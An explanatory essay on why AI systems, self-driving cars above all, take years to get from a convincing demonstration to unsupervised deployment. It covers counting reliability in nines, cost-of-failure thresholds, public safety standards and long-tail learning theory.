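# Reliability Thresholds, Rare Cases and Overpredicted AI Deployment

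## Average performance, reliability and rare cases

AI systems have often performed a task in a demonstration years before they could be trusted to do it alone, and people who forecast from the demonstration have often expected the product too early. Self-driving cars are the longest-running example. In July 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States on a trip they called "No Hands Across America", in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2% of the way (Crowe, *Back to the Future*, 2015). Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering paid rides without safety drivers to a few hundred invited customers around Phoenix, Arizona, in the summer of 2019 (Bloomberg News, *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona*, 2020). It opened the driverless rides to its ordinary customers on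 8 October 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip (Waymo, 2020).

The 98.2% figure overstates what the minivan could do. Its computer only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. They also took the wheel when they met fresh asphalt without lane markings, a low sun or confusing shadows, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). Twenty years later, a car from the parts supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a 3,400-mile trip from San Francisco to New York. Its drivers stepped in once where traffic was weaving through a construction zone and once when the car would not move into a busy left lane, Fox Business reported in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*. The percentage had risen by less than one point in two decades, which suggests that the share of miles driven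 autonomously was a poor measure of what had improved.

Pomerleau recalled the forecast made at the time of the 1995 trip that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. That was too early by at least five years. In 2015 he predicted that commercial self-driving vehicles were another five or ten years away, which was about right.

### Counting in nines

Reliability is how often, and how consistently, a system does a task correctly in real use. Engineers count it in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A success rate p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, which puts the 1995 minivan at about 1.7 and the Delphi car at two. The count is useful because a small percentage gain near 100% can greatly reduce failures. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but removes nine out of every ten failures.

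Some engineers use "reliability" to mean more than the rate of success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and found four recurring properties. A reliable system behaves the same way on repeated runs, holds up when conditions change, can predict when it is likely to fail, and does limited damage when it fails. All four affect whether anyone can trust a system to work unsupervised, but the success rate is the place to start.

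Many of the failures that remain in a good system come from edge cases, situations that rarely or never came up in its training and testing. Jochem gave an example three decades after the trip, in an interview for *Where autonomous vehicles will go next* (Lindahl, 2026). In winter, people in Pittsburgh put chairs in parking spots to save them. Local drivers understand this at once, but a self-driving car from elsewhere has to learn it. Each kind of edge case adds little to the overall failure rate, but there are so many kinds that together they account for a large share of failures. This is called the long tail, and fixing one case, such as the parking chair, does not fix another, such as the unmarked asphalt.

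How much a failure matters depends on whether the system is supervised, meaning that a person checks the result or is ready to step in before harm is done. Waymo ran both supervised and unsupervised services in Phoenix in 2020. Between 5% and 10% of its rides that year, before the October opening, had no driver. It also offered the public rides with a trained operator on board to monitor the car. In *New Paper*, the post that accompanied their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that tools that assist a person get a reliability "discount" because someone reviews the output. A coding assistant that occasionally suggests a wrong variable name is a nuisance, but they would not accept the same variability from an agent running an industrial plant.

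Demonstration-level capability is the ability to do a task in chosen or typical conditions, usually with a person ready to step in. The 1995 minivan had this capability for steering on highways. Deployment-level capability is the ability to do the task in the conditions of a stated real use, at the success rate that use requires. The use must be stated because the consequences of failure differ greatly from one use to another. A language model might be good enough to draft a customer's refund letter for a clerk to read, but not good enough to send the letter itself.

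### What an average leaves out

The best-known statement of the problem for machine learning is a blog post by Alyssa Vance (2022), *Humans are very reliable agents*. Vance wanted to explain why AI had advanced quickly in language and image generation while self-driving cars seemed to have stalled. Google started its car project four years before the deep learning boom, and thirteen years after starting, it still had no large-scale service. Vance argued that researchers score their models on average-case performance, the share of ordinary test items a model gets right, whereas a self-driving car has to match human worst-case performance. Vance used "worst-case performance" to mean how rarely people make a disastrous mistake across all the situations they meet, not the single worst thing a driver could do.

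Vance's example of the first kind of score is MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, on which the best models score about 99.9%. The test has only 10,000 images, so that score leaves about ten errors, and a handful of the images are ambiguous. Such a test cannot distinguish a system with three nines of reliability from one with six. The best figure Vance could find came from Redwood Research, which was working on worst-case behaviour in text generation and had reached about 99.997%, or four and a half nines.

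An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random, though a user could work around only the predictable failures. The average doesn't distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file either.

The models of late 2026 are far better than those of 2022, but they are still less reliable than their average scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also measured how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four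 tries each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

That is a big drop, but a smaller one than random errors would produce. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in a few groups of questions, while the models answer most groups reliably. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than a user would see on easy questions in general. The people who tried the original question in each group got 90.8% right, so the best models beat them on average, even though the questions were chosen for being easy for humans.

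### How reliable a human driver is

Vance compared the machine scores with a rough estimate of human reliability. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in ten billion, or ten nines of reliability (Vance mistakenly wrote eleven). Vance did similar calculations for other work, including cosmetic surgery, which kills about one healthy patient in 300,000. If an operation has two hundred chances for a fatal error, a machine surgeon would need to avoid each one 99.999998% of the time to match that rate.

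The road figure can be brought up to date, and it does not need the guess about decisions. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), put the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024 and the second lowest since its records began in 1975. The sum is short:

- 1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.000000011 deaths per mile
- 1 − 0.000000011 = 0.999999989, or 99.9999989% of miles without a death

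The 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is one death for every 91 million miles, or seven full nines and almost an eighth. The estimate for the first half of 2026 is lower, at 1.02, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, but that is also seven full nines. The full-year figure is safer to use because the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, lower than the rate for the whole year.

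The number of nines in a reliability figure depends on what is being counted. At the 2025 death rate, there would be one death in about 32,000 trips over the full 2,849 miles of the 1995 route, which is only four full nines. Per decision, on Vance's assumption, the same drivers on the same roads reach about ten nines. For the same reason, subtracting the minivan's 98.2% from the human 99.9999989% doesn't show how much improvement is still needed. The first figure is the share of miles on which the computer steered, so it falls when a researcher takes the wheel in a patch of low sun, while the second is the share of miles on which nobody died.

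Vance's readers raised several objections in the comments, and some are convincing. One wrote that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. This seems correct, and it removes most of the case for ten nines, though it doesn't change the per-mile rate. Another said it was unfair to compare accuracy at labelling images with accuracy at avoiding catastrophe, because a driver who sees something strange ahead can slow down without identifying it. A system with mediocre recognition could therefore still be safe if it stops when it should. The same commenter thought a digit reader that could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of images might reach six or seven nines on the rest, but another commenter doubted that anyone could get a network to do this well on harder tasks.

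Other commenters gave part of the credit to road and vehicle engineers, who have spent a century making human mistakes less deadly. That is a fair point about human nature, but it matters less for the choice between a person and a machine, since a driverless car uses the same roads and crumple zones. The engineering may even favor human drivers, because engineers shaped those roads around the mistakes that people make, and software makes different ones.

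There was also a dispute over which human drivers to use for comparison. The death rate of 1.10 includes drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep, so the rate for alert drivers is lower. One reader replied that the proper comparison is with whoever the machine replaces, and a taxi driver is probably sober. If so, a robotaxi has to be somewhat safer than the national average.

Vance's argument still holds after these corrections, though it is narrower than the headline numbers. People do some dangerous tasks with a failure rate far too low for an ordinary benchmark to measure, so a model's score of 99.9% on such a benchmark is no evidence that it can match them.

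### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has given the most quoted account of why it takes so long to turn a working demonstration into a reliable product. In October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a ride in an early Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he concluded that the product was very close, but it took most of another decade. He now describes the work as a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is a constant amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine. Getting from there to 99% takes as much work again, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%.

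If he is right, average accuracy can mislead an observer about how much work remains. Suppose each nine takes a year. The success rate rises from zero to 90% in the first year, to 99% in the second and to 99.9% in the third. On a chart of average accuracy, the system looks finished after two years. If the use needs eight nines, six years of work remain, and they will add less than one percentage point to the chart.

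Karpathy's own evidence is an experienced engineer's impression, not a measurement. He thought his team at Tesla had got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years, and he did not say whether he meant nines per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre. If his estimate is right, eight nines would take 13 to 20 years at the same pace. Whether each nine takes the same amount of work is a separate question with its own evidence.

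The hypothesis examined here is that the last few percent of reliability take years to achieve where failures are serious and nobody is checking. Getting from a convincing demonstration to a system people can leave alone would then take a long time, often longer than producing the demonstration. The best support for this comes from one industry. Karpathy limits the claim to work where failure has serious consequences. He excludes casual programming with AI but includes production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's personal data.

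Patel pressed Karpathy on whether the history of self-driving cars applies to other AI at all. He argued that developers spent much of that decade teaching cars to perceive the world and handle slightly unfamiliar situations, and that today's general models can already do much of that. Deploying one in a new field might be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but would not take ten years. Karpathy was not sure he agreed, because language models still have many gaps, but he granted that software should spread much faster than anything that touches the physical world.

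Rabanser and colleagues share Karpathy's expectation that each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the last, but they also list ways they could be wrong. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work needs three to five nines of reliability before erratic failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. Yet they concede that a straight line through their own reliability scores would reach 100% in three years. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, the time it takes can vary, and a field that puts ten times the money and computing power into the problem may get through its nines much faster than Tesla's team did.

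## How the cost of failure sets the required success rate

How many nines a task needs before people can leave it to a machine depends mostly on what a failure costs. Let B be the value of a correct result, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and p the system's success rate. Let H be the net value of having a person do the task instead, after subtracting their pay and the cost of their mistakes. Unsupervised use pays when

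pB − (1 − p)L > H

which rearranges to

p > (H + L) / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the required success rate. Suppose a correct result is worth 10 and the person's work is worth 4. If an error costs 10, the system has to be right 70% of the time. If an error costs 1,000, it needs 99.4%, and at 100,000 it needs 99.994%. A system with a 90% success rate is well above the requirement when an error costs 10, but when an error costs 1,000 it would lose 91 per task on average.

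The highest tolerable failure rate is (B − H) / (B + L). When L is much larger than B, each tenfold rise in the cost of an error requires about one more nine of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%.

Holding H at 4 while the cost of an error rises amounts to assuming that the person becomes more careful as the stakes grow. When an error costs 100,000, even an unpaid person could fail only about once in 16,700 tries for their work to be worth 4. If the person instead has a fixed success rate q and costs w to employ, the condition becomes p > q − w / (B + L). The machine can be a little worse than the person because it saves their wage, but that allowance shrinks as the stakes rise. If the person is right 99.9% of the time and costs 3, the machine needs a success rate of 84.9% when an error costs 10, 99.6% when it costs 1,000 and 99.84% when it costs 5,000. The requirement approaches the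 person's own success rate, which may be well below 100%.

### Adding a reviewer

Now add a reviewer who costs c per task and catches a share d of the errors, which a person then redoes. Use pays when

pB + (1 − p)[dH − (1 − d)L] − c > H

Suppose that, in the task where an error costs 1,000, the system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer costs 1. If the reviewer catches 99% of errors, the left side is about 7.4, compared with 4 for a person's work. If the reviewer catches 90%, it is about −1.6, and the office would do better without the system. The system breaks even with a person's work when the reviewer catches about 95.6% of errors. Whether the same software helps or harms an office can therefore depend on how many errors its reviewers catch. This example does not show how many they catch in practice.

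The table gives the required success rate with B at 10, H at 4 and a reviewer who costs 1.

| Cost of an uncaught error | No reviewer | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 32% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 95.3% | 68.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.994% | 99.95% | 99.5% |

At the highest stakes, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors lowers the success rate the system needs by about one nine, for example from 99.99% to 99.9%. A reviewer who catches 99% lowers it by about two.

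*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) extends this calculation by letting workers choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Checking harder catches more errors, with diminishing returns. In the model, the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, so a tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to delegate everything and the other nothing. The worker may also lose less from an error than the employer does. In the paper's example, a failure means a loss of 6 for the worker and 12 for the employer. Such a worker can rationally skip checks that the employer would want, and a better AI sometimes makes skipping them more tempting.

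That result is theoretical, but it suggests that L depends on whose losses are included, which the simple formula doesn't show. A company that bears only part of the damage from its system's errors will find unsupervised use profitable at a success rate that is too low for everyone else.

### Which tasks tolerate failure

Tasks that are easy to check can tolerate a lot of failure. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, using tasks that took an experienced professional seven hours on average. Expert graders judged the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's only 47.6% of the time. Even so, the researchers estimated that professionals could save time and money by trying OpenAI's models first, checking the output, and doing the job themselves if it was not good enough.

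If a task takes seven hours and a check takes one, the model only has to succeed more than one time in seven, or about 14%, for a single try to save time on average. One hour is a roughly realistic checking time, since the graders took over an hour for each comparison. But this calculation holds only if a professional can recognise bad work, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that their experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time about which piece of work was better.

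Errors also do less harm when people can reverse them, as when a programmer rolls back a bad change to a draft. Nobody can take back a wrong dose of a drug.

Some tasks are worth attempting even if success is rare. For example, a system that proposes molecules for new drugs might produce hits worth 10,000 each and duds that each waste 10 in laboratory time. If no person would have found the hits, H is zero, and the required success rate is 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%.

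At the other end, some work where errors are both expensive and hard to spot needs a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile. With B at 10 and H at 4, 98% is the threshold when an error costs 290, or 29 times the value of a correct result. Routine work such as invoice processing can reach that ratio, since processing an invoice correctly might be worth a few dollars and paying the wrong supplier can cost hundreds. This is also why a manager can't use an AI agent's time horizon, usually the length of task it completes half the time, to decide how long a task to hand over.

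Equal gains in a benchmark score can therefore differ greatly in practical value. For the drug search, going from 0% to 1% turns a useless system into a valuable one, and later gains only improve the hit rate. For an autopilot, going from 50% to 90% makes no practical difference, because nobody would let either version fly alone, but a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point near 100% might make it usable.

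### Which human to match

The formula compares the machine with whoever it replaces, but a regulator has to pick one standard for all vehicles. The law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland offered three options for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and the average driver. According to the British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

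Lawmakers and regulators have mostly chosen the careful human driver as the benchmark for self-driving vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the safety of "careful and competent human drivers" the minimum, and the government now proposes to set the standard at that minimum. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, which also require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

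The British government rejects the average driver as the safety standard because impaired and careless people lower the average. It also opposes a standard higher than its own, partly for practical reasons. It argues that nobody has defined one that testers could measure, and that demanding more than the international rules do would delay cars that might save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this approach was unambitious given what the technology can do, and warned that a low standard could weaken public acceptance.

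"Careful and competent" is hard to put into the formula because the draft British principles describe behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, but give no crash rate. This leaves the standard open to interpretation. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it meant a higher standard.

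Yet most of the drivers in those workshops also believed that the majority of British drivers are already careful and competent, while the researchers' recommendations equate "careful and competent" with the very best drivers. If the drivers are right, the standard is not far from the average that the participants rejected. A few people wanted near-perfection. One non-driver in Leicester argued instead that people forgive human drivers their accidents and should give automated cars the same chance.

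The performance of a careful driver seems a reasonable standard for deciding whether a self-driving car may go on the road. It is higher than the average driver's performance, but it doesn't require a car to avoid crashes that no one could avoid. The standard has to be expressed as a number before anyone can tell whether a car has met it.

### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) measured this demand indirectly in China, and *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) extended the method to South Korea. Respondents saw a range of death rates, from one person in 1,000 each year to one in 10 million, and said how acceptable each would be. Some judged human driving and others judged self-driving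 cars. The studies then compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept. The rate accepted for human driving averaged 4.7 times the rate accepted for self-driving cars in China and 5.5 times in South Korea, so people implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be about five times as safe. For injuries, the Chinese ratio was only 2.4.

Those answers don't reliably predict what people will do. The death rate from human driving that half of the South Korean respondents would accept is about one eighth of the country's actual rate, yet South Koreans still drive. The ratio between the acceptable rates for the two kinds of car may be more informative than either rate alone, but it comes from the same stated preferences.

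*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found similarly high demands among Americans. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. One reason could be that people think they drive more safely than average. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving higher wanted the car to be safer.

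Shariff and colleagues tested whether this inflated self-image was the cause by telling half the participants in another study that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own rating from about the 73rd percentile of drivers to the 61st. They also accepted less safety from human drivers, but the safety they required of self-driving cars did not measurably change, so an inflated self-image is at most part of the explanation. In an experiment with 292 Chinese students, Liu and colleagues found that lower trust in the machine, rather than greater fear of it, explained why people were less willing to accept its risks at equal safety.

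British respondents were easier to satisfy. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci reported a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people that used the careful and competent driver as its baseline. About 37% would use a car as safe as that driver, 57% one slightly safer, and three in four one much safer. The respondents also underestimated how dangerous human driving is. Their average guess for the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023 was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) makes the related criticism that research in this area mostly measures how risky people find automated cars and rarely how risky they find the human drivers around them.

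Experience with the technology has not made American drivers more comfortable with self-driving cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* found that their comfort with robotaxis and private self-driving cars declined between 2019 and 2025, while their comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose.

The public's demand for four or five times the safety amounts to only 0.6 to 0.7 of a nine. If Karpathy is right that each nine takes about the same work, meeting that demand would take less work than adding one full nine. For developers who are still several nines short of a human driver, closing that gap is a much larger problem than the choice of standard.

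### The cost of waiting for perfection

Gaining even part of a nine of reliability can take years, and people die on the roads in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, makes the best-known case against waiting. They modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In all of them, introducing self-driving cars when they were just better than the average driver saved more lives in the long run than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of them, it also saved more lives in the near term.

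RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve to 90% safer by 2035, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until the cars are almost perfect, sales start in 2040, and the cars have saved 580,000 lives by 2070, even though people adopt them faster.

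Most of the difference comes from the 20-year delay, which depends on Kalra and Groves's assumption that the cars would improve mainly by driving more miles. A ban on imperfect cars would therefore also slow their improvement. Each trip makes later trips safer, a benefit beyond the B in the formula, so deployment is worthwhile at a lower success rate. If developers can learn nearly as much from simulation and supervised test fleets, the delay shrinks and so does the harm from waiting. The 2020 starting point was also hypothetical, because nobody could buy such a car that year.

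Shariff and colleagues raise a different difficulty: self-driving cars save lives only if people ride in them. If one American in nine would ride in a car that is 10% safer, releasing it early may not produce as many miles of driving as the RAND model assumes, and early crashes could discourage people from riding in the better cars that follow.

Kalra accepted much of this. (Her husband was then president of the self-driving company Nuro, which RAND says had no influence on the report.) She said a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and that this might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. A fatal error by a machine would then have a larger L than the same error by a person. She thought the right time to deploy the cars was probably when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

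## Why rare situations make each further gain slower

As a system becomes more reliable, its remaining failures come from increasingly rare situations. A test fleet of self-driving cars meets the common situations early, and engineers fix the failures they cause. The fleet then has to drive further to find each new problem, and fixing it prevents fewer failures than the previous fix did.

### A model of the long tail

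The simplest mathematical version comes from Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, written at the AI company DeepMind. A learner meets situations one at a time and remembers each kind it has met. It fails only on a kind it has never seen. The i-th most common kind turns up with a frequency proportional to i^(−a), where a smaller a means a heavier tail. (Hutter writes α + 1 for a.)

After n encounters, the learner has met most of the kinds whose frequency is above about 1/n, which means roughly the first n^(1/a) kinds. Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer kinds gives the chance that the next situation is new. It shrinks roughly as

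n^(−(1 − 1/a))

When a = 2, the failure rate falls in proportion to one over the square root of n, so cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as much exposure. The most common kind of situation then accounts for 61% of encounters, and the tenth most common for 0.6%.

| Encounters so far | Different kinds met | Chance that the next encounter is a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 13 | 6.9% |
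| 10,000 | about 138 | 0.69% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,380 | 0.069% |

Each successive fix also removes a smaller share of the remaining failures. Once engineers have fixed the ten most common kinds of failure, fixing the eleventh removes about 9% of the failures that remain. After a hundred fixes, the next one removes about 1%, and after a thousand, about 0.1%.

These results depend heavily on *a*. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about 32 times the exposure at *a* = 3 and a thousand times at *a* = 1.5. Using the model to predict a date for any real product requires measuring *a* for that product's failures.

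### Equal work or a hundred times the exposure

Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, looks incompatible with this slowdown. If work means exposure, Hutter's model gives equal work per nine only when there are a limited number of kinds of situation, m, and all are equally common. The unseen share then falls as e^(−n/m) after n encounters, so each nine takes about 2.3 × m more encounters.

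The two accounts can still agree about calendar time. Suppose a developer's total exposure doubles every year. At a = 2, each new nine requires a hundredfold increase in total exposure, which takes 6.6 years. An engineer on the project might reasonably feel that each nine took the same work, even though each took a hundred times the exposure of the one before.

If each nine needed a fixed amount of exposure, the same developer would gain nines faster each year. A system with one nine after the first year would have two after the second, four after the third and eight after the fourth. The difference is even larger for a developer whose fleet stops growing. If its first nine took a year, it would gain another every year with a fixed amount of exposure per nine, but at a = 2 the second would arrive only at the end of year 100.

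A growing fleet also encounters more new kinds of situations each year, even as each mile gets safer. With exposure doubling every year and a = 2, the failure rate falls by 29% a year, but the number of new kinds encountered each year rises by 41%. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that Waymo's cars kept running into situations they were not prepared for as the company spread to 15 American cities. The model predicts more such reports even when a fleet is improving, so they are weak evidence that the cars are getting worse.

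### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that road testing can find enough of the rare situations. In his slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he compares two cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles.

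In the first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Over the billion miles of testing, the developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the second case, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The developer sees only about 1% of them during testing, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

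The two cars have the same failure rate when testing starts, so developers can't tell from that rate how much testing will help. They can tell from how often the same kinds of surprises recur. Each developer would record about 1,000 surprises, but the first would keep seeing the same 100 kinds, while nearly all of the second developer's would be different from one another.

Koopman's second case is an illustration, and his slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if the real world is like that, a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough. The car would also need to recognise when it has met something unfamiliar, so that it can stay safe without knowing what the thing is.

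In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that an edge case can consist entirely of ordinary things. A person with a hand on a stop sign's pole may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, in which case the car should stop, let them cross and then go. But if the pole is not fixed in the ground, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this combination.

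He thinks catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He offers no measurement of the tail of rare cases to support this estimate.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

In Hutter's model, one encounter is enough to learn a situation, but real networks need more. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions, makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, though he says the cause isn't known.

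*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives a more general explanation. During training, a computer takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's parameters should change to do better on each one, and averages the results. This average, the gradient, is the training signal. Dangerous moments contain nearly all the information about avoiding crashes. The contributions from ordinary driving average out to about zero over a huge sample, but they don't cancel exactly in any one batch, so they add noise to the gradient.

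Suppose one clip in a million shows a dangerous moment. A batch of 1,000 clips will contain none 99.9% of the time. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the training signal is at least a million times what it would be if the calculation ignored the ordinary clips. Averaging out that noise would take a million times as many clips. As the car improves, dangerous moments become rarer and the signal gets weaker.

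The millionfold figure is probably too pessimistic for most of training. It assumes that ordinary clips change the parameters as much as dangerous ones do, which Liu and Feng say is roughly true at the beginning. Once a network handles ordinary driving, ordinary clips should produce smaller corrections.

Liu and Feng also say the shape of the tail is not essential. An event that happens once in a million clips is hard to learn even if it is the only rare event. This problem is separate from Koopman's, and a developer can face both.

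Training on the rare events alone would require someone to define and find them first. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) note that the network needs examples of near misses as well as crashes. Showing the network extra copies of rare examples has limited benefit. According to the 2024 paper, existing rebalancing methods usually handle data in which common cases outnumber rare ones by less than 1,000 to one, but the ratio in safety-critical driving tasks often exceeds a million to one.

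Targeted data works for situations that are only moderately rare. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used driving data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They took one manoeuvre their network did badly, joining a main road from a side road, and raised the number of examples from 643 to 2,569 while keeping the training set the same size. The average distance between the network's planned path and the human driver's fell by 23%. But 643 examples in about 2 million is one in 3,100, hundreds of times more common than Liu and Feng's one in a million.

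### A world that keeps changing

So far we have treated the list of situations as fixed, but streets change. Rental electric scooters spread through American cities in 2018, so driving data from before then would contain very few of them. Self-driving cars also encounter different road layouts and customs in each new city. Koopman's examples include families walking to worship on Friday evenings and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green.

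Changes on the road limit what exposure can achieve. If everything a fleet learns goes out of date after ten years, only the last ten years of driving count towards n, so a fleet of constant size stops improving after a decade. A larger fleet would level off at a lower failure rate, because it meets each new situation sooner and one car's encounter can help train all the others.

### Learning rules instead of cases

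One objection to this pessimism is that Hutter's learner only memorises. A system that generalises can handle many situations it has never seen, so it doesn't have to learn the rare ones one at a time. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believes it captures a true reason why errors fall the way they do.

Koopman's stop sign example shows how much it could matter whether a learner memorises or understands. A hundred familiar things can form 161,700 combinations of three. A learner that memorised would have to see every combination, while one that understood the hundred things and how they affect each other might handle most combinations at once.

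The learning curve could then be S-shaped. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with data built from layers of reusable rules. With such data, the error stays high until the learner has seen enough examples to work out the rules, and then drops quickly. If driving is like this, someone who extrapolated from the flat early part of the curve would be far too pessimistic.

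Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, made a practical version of this argument to Tech Brew (2026). He compared collecting edge cases to a game of Pokémon that nobody can finish, because there are so many rare situations that cars always meet a new one. A 16-year-old who has just finished driver's education has seen very little, yet can reason through an unfamiliar situation. Olson thinks that rote learning needs hundreds of millions of miles and that a system able to reason about people's behaviour needs far fewer. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells such a system, but the teenager is still a counterexample to the idea that safe driving requires having seen everything.

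There is some direct evidence that driving networks generalise in this way. Zheng and colleagues trained networks on data with no examples of steering around an obstacle on a highway or waiting in a queue to turn. A network trained on 50,000 examples of other driving did worse in these situations than in similar ones from its training data. With 2 million examples, the gap was much smaller, and the network did better on the highway obstacles than on some kinds of driving that were in its training data. It had apparently combined fast driving with going around obstacles at low speed. However, both missing situations were fairly ordinary, and the researchers scored planned paths without letting the network's mistakes affect the situations it faced next.

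Every driving network has to generalise, because hardly any traffic scene repeats exactly, but extra data still brings diminishing returns. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, ten times as much data cut the average path error by only about 35%. Safety scores in simulation rose quickly at first, then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found an even steeper cost at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They trained a simple network on up to 8,192 hours of driving and estimated how much more data it would need to predict the driver's path better:

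- about 4,000 more hours for a 1% improvement
- about 29,000 for 3%
- about 273,000 for 5%

A larger network matched the small one's best result with 63% less data, so part of the slowdown came from the small network's size. In a simulator, the average distance the networks drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. Rare situations can't explain that, because the test mostly involved staying in a lane on a quiet highway. The researchers partly blamed imitation learning, in which a small mistake takes the car into positions that the human drivers' examples don't cover.

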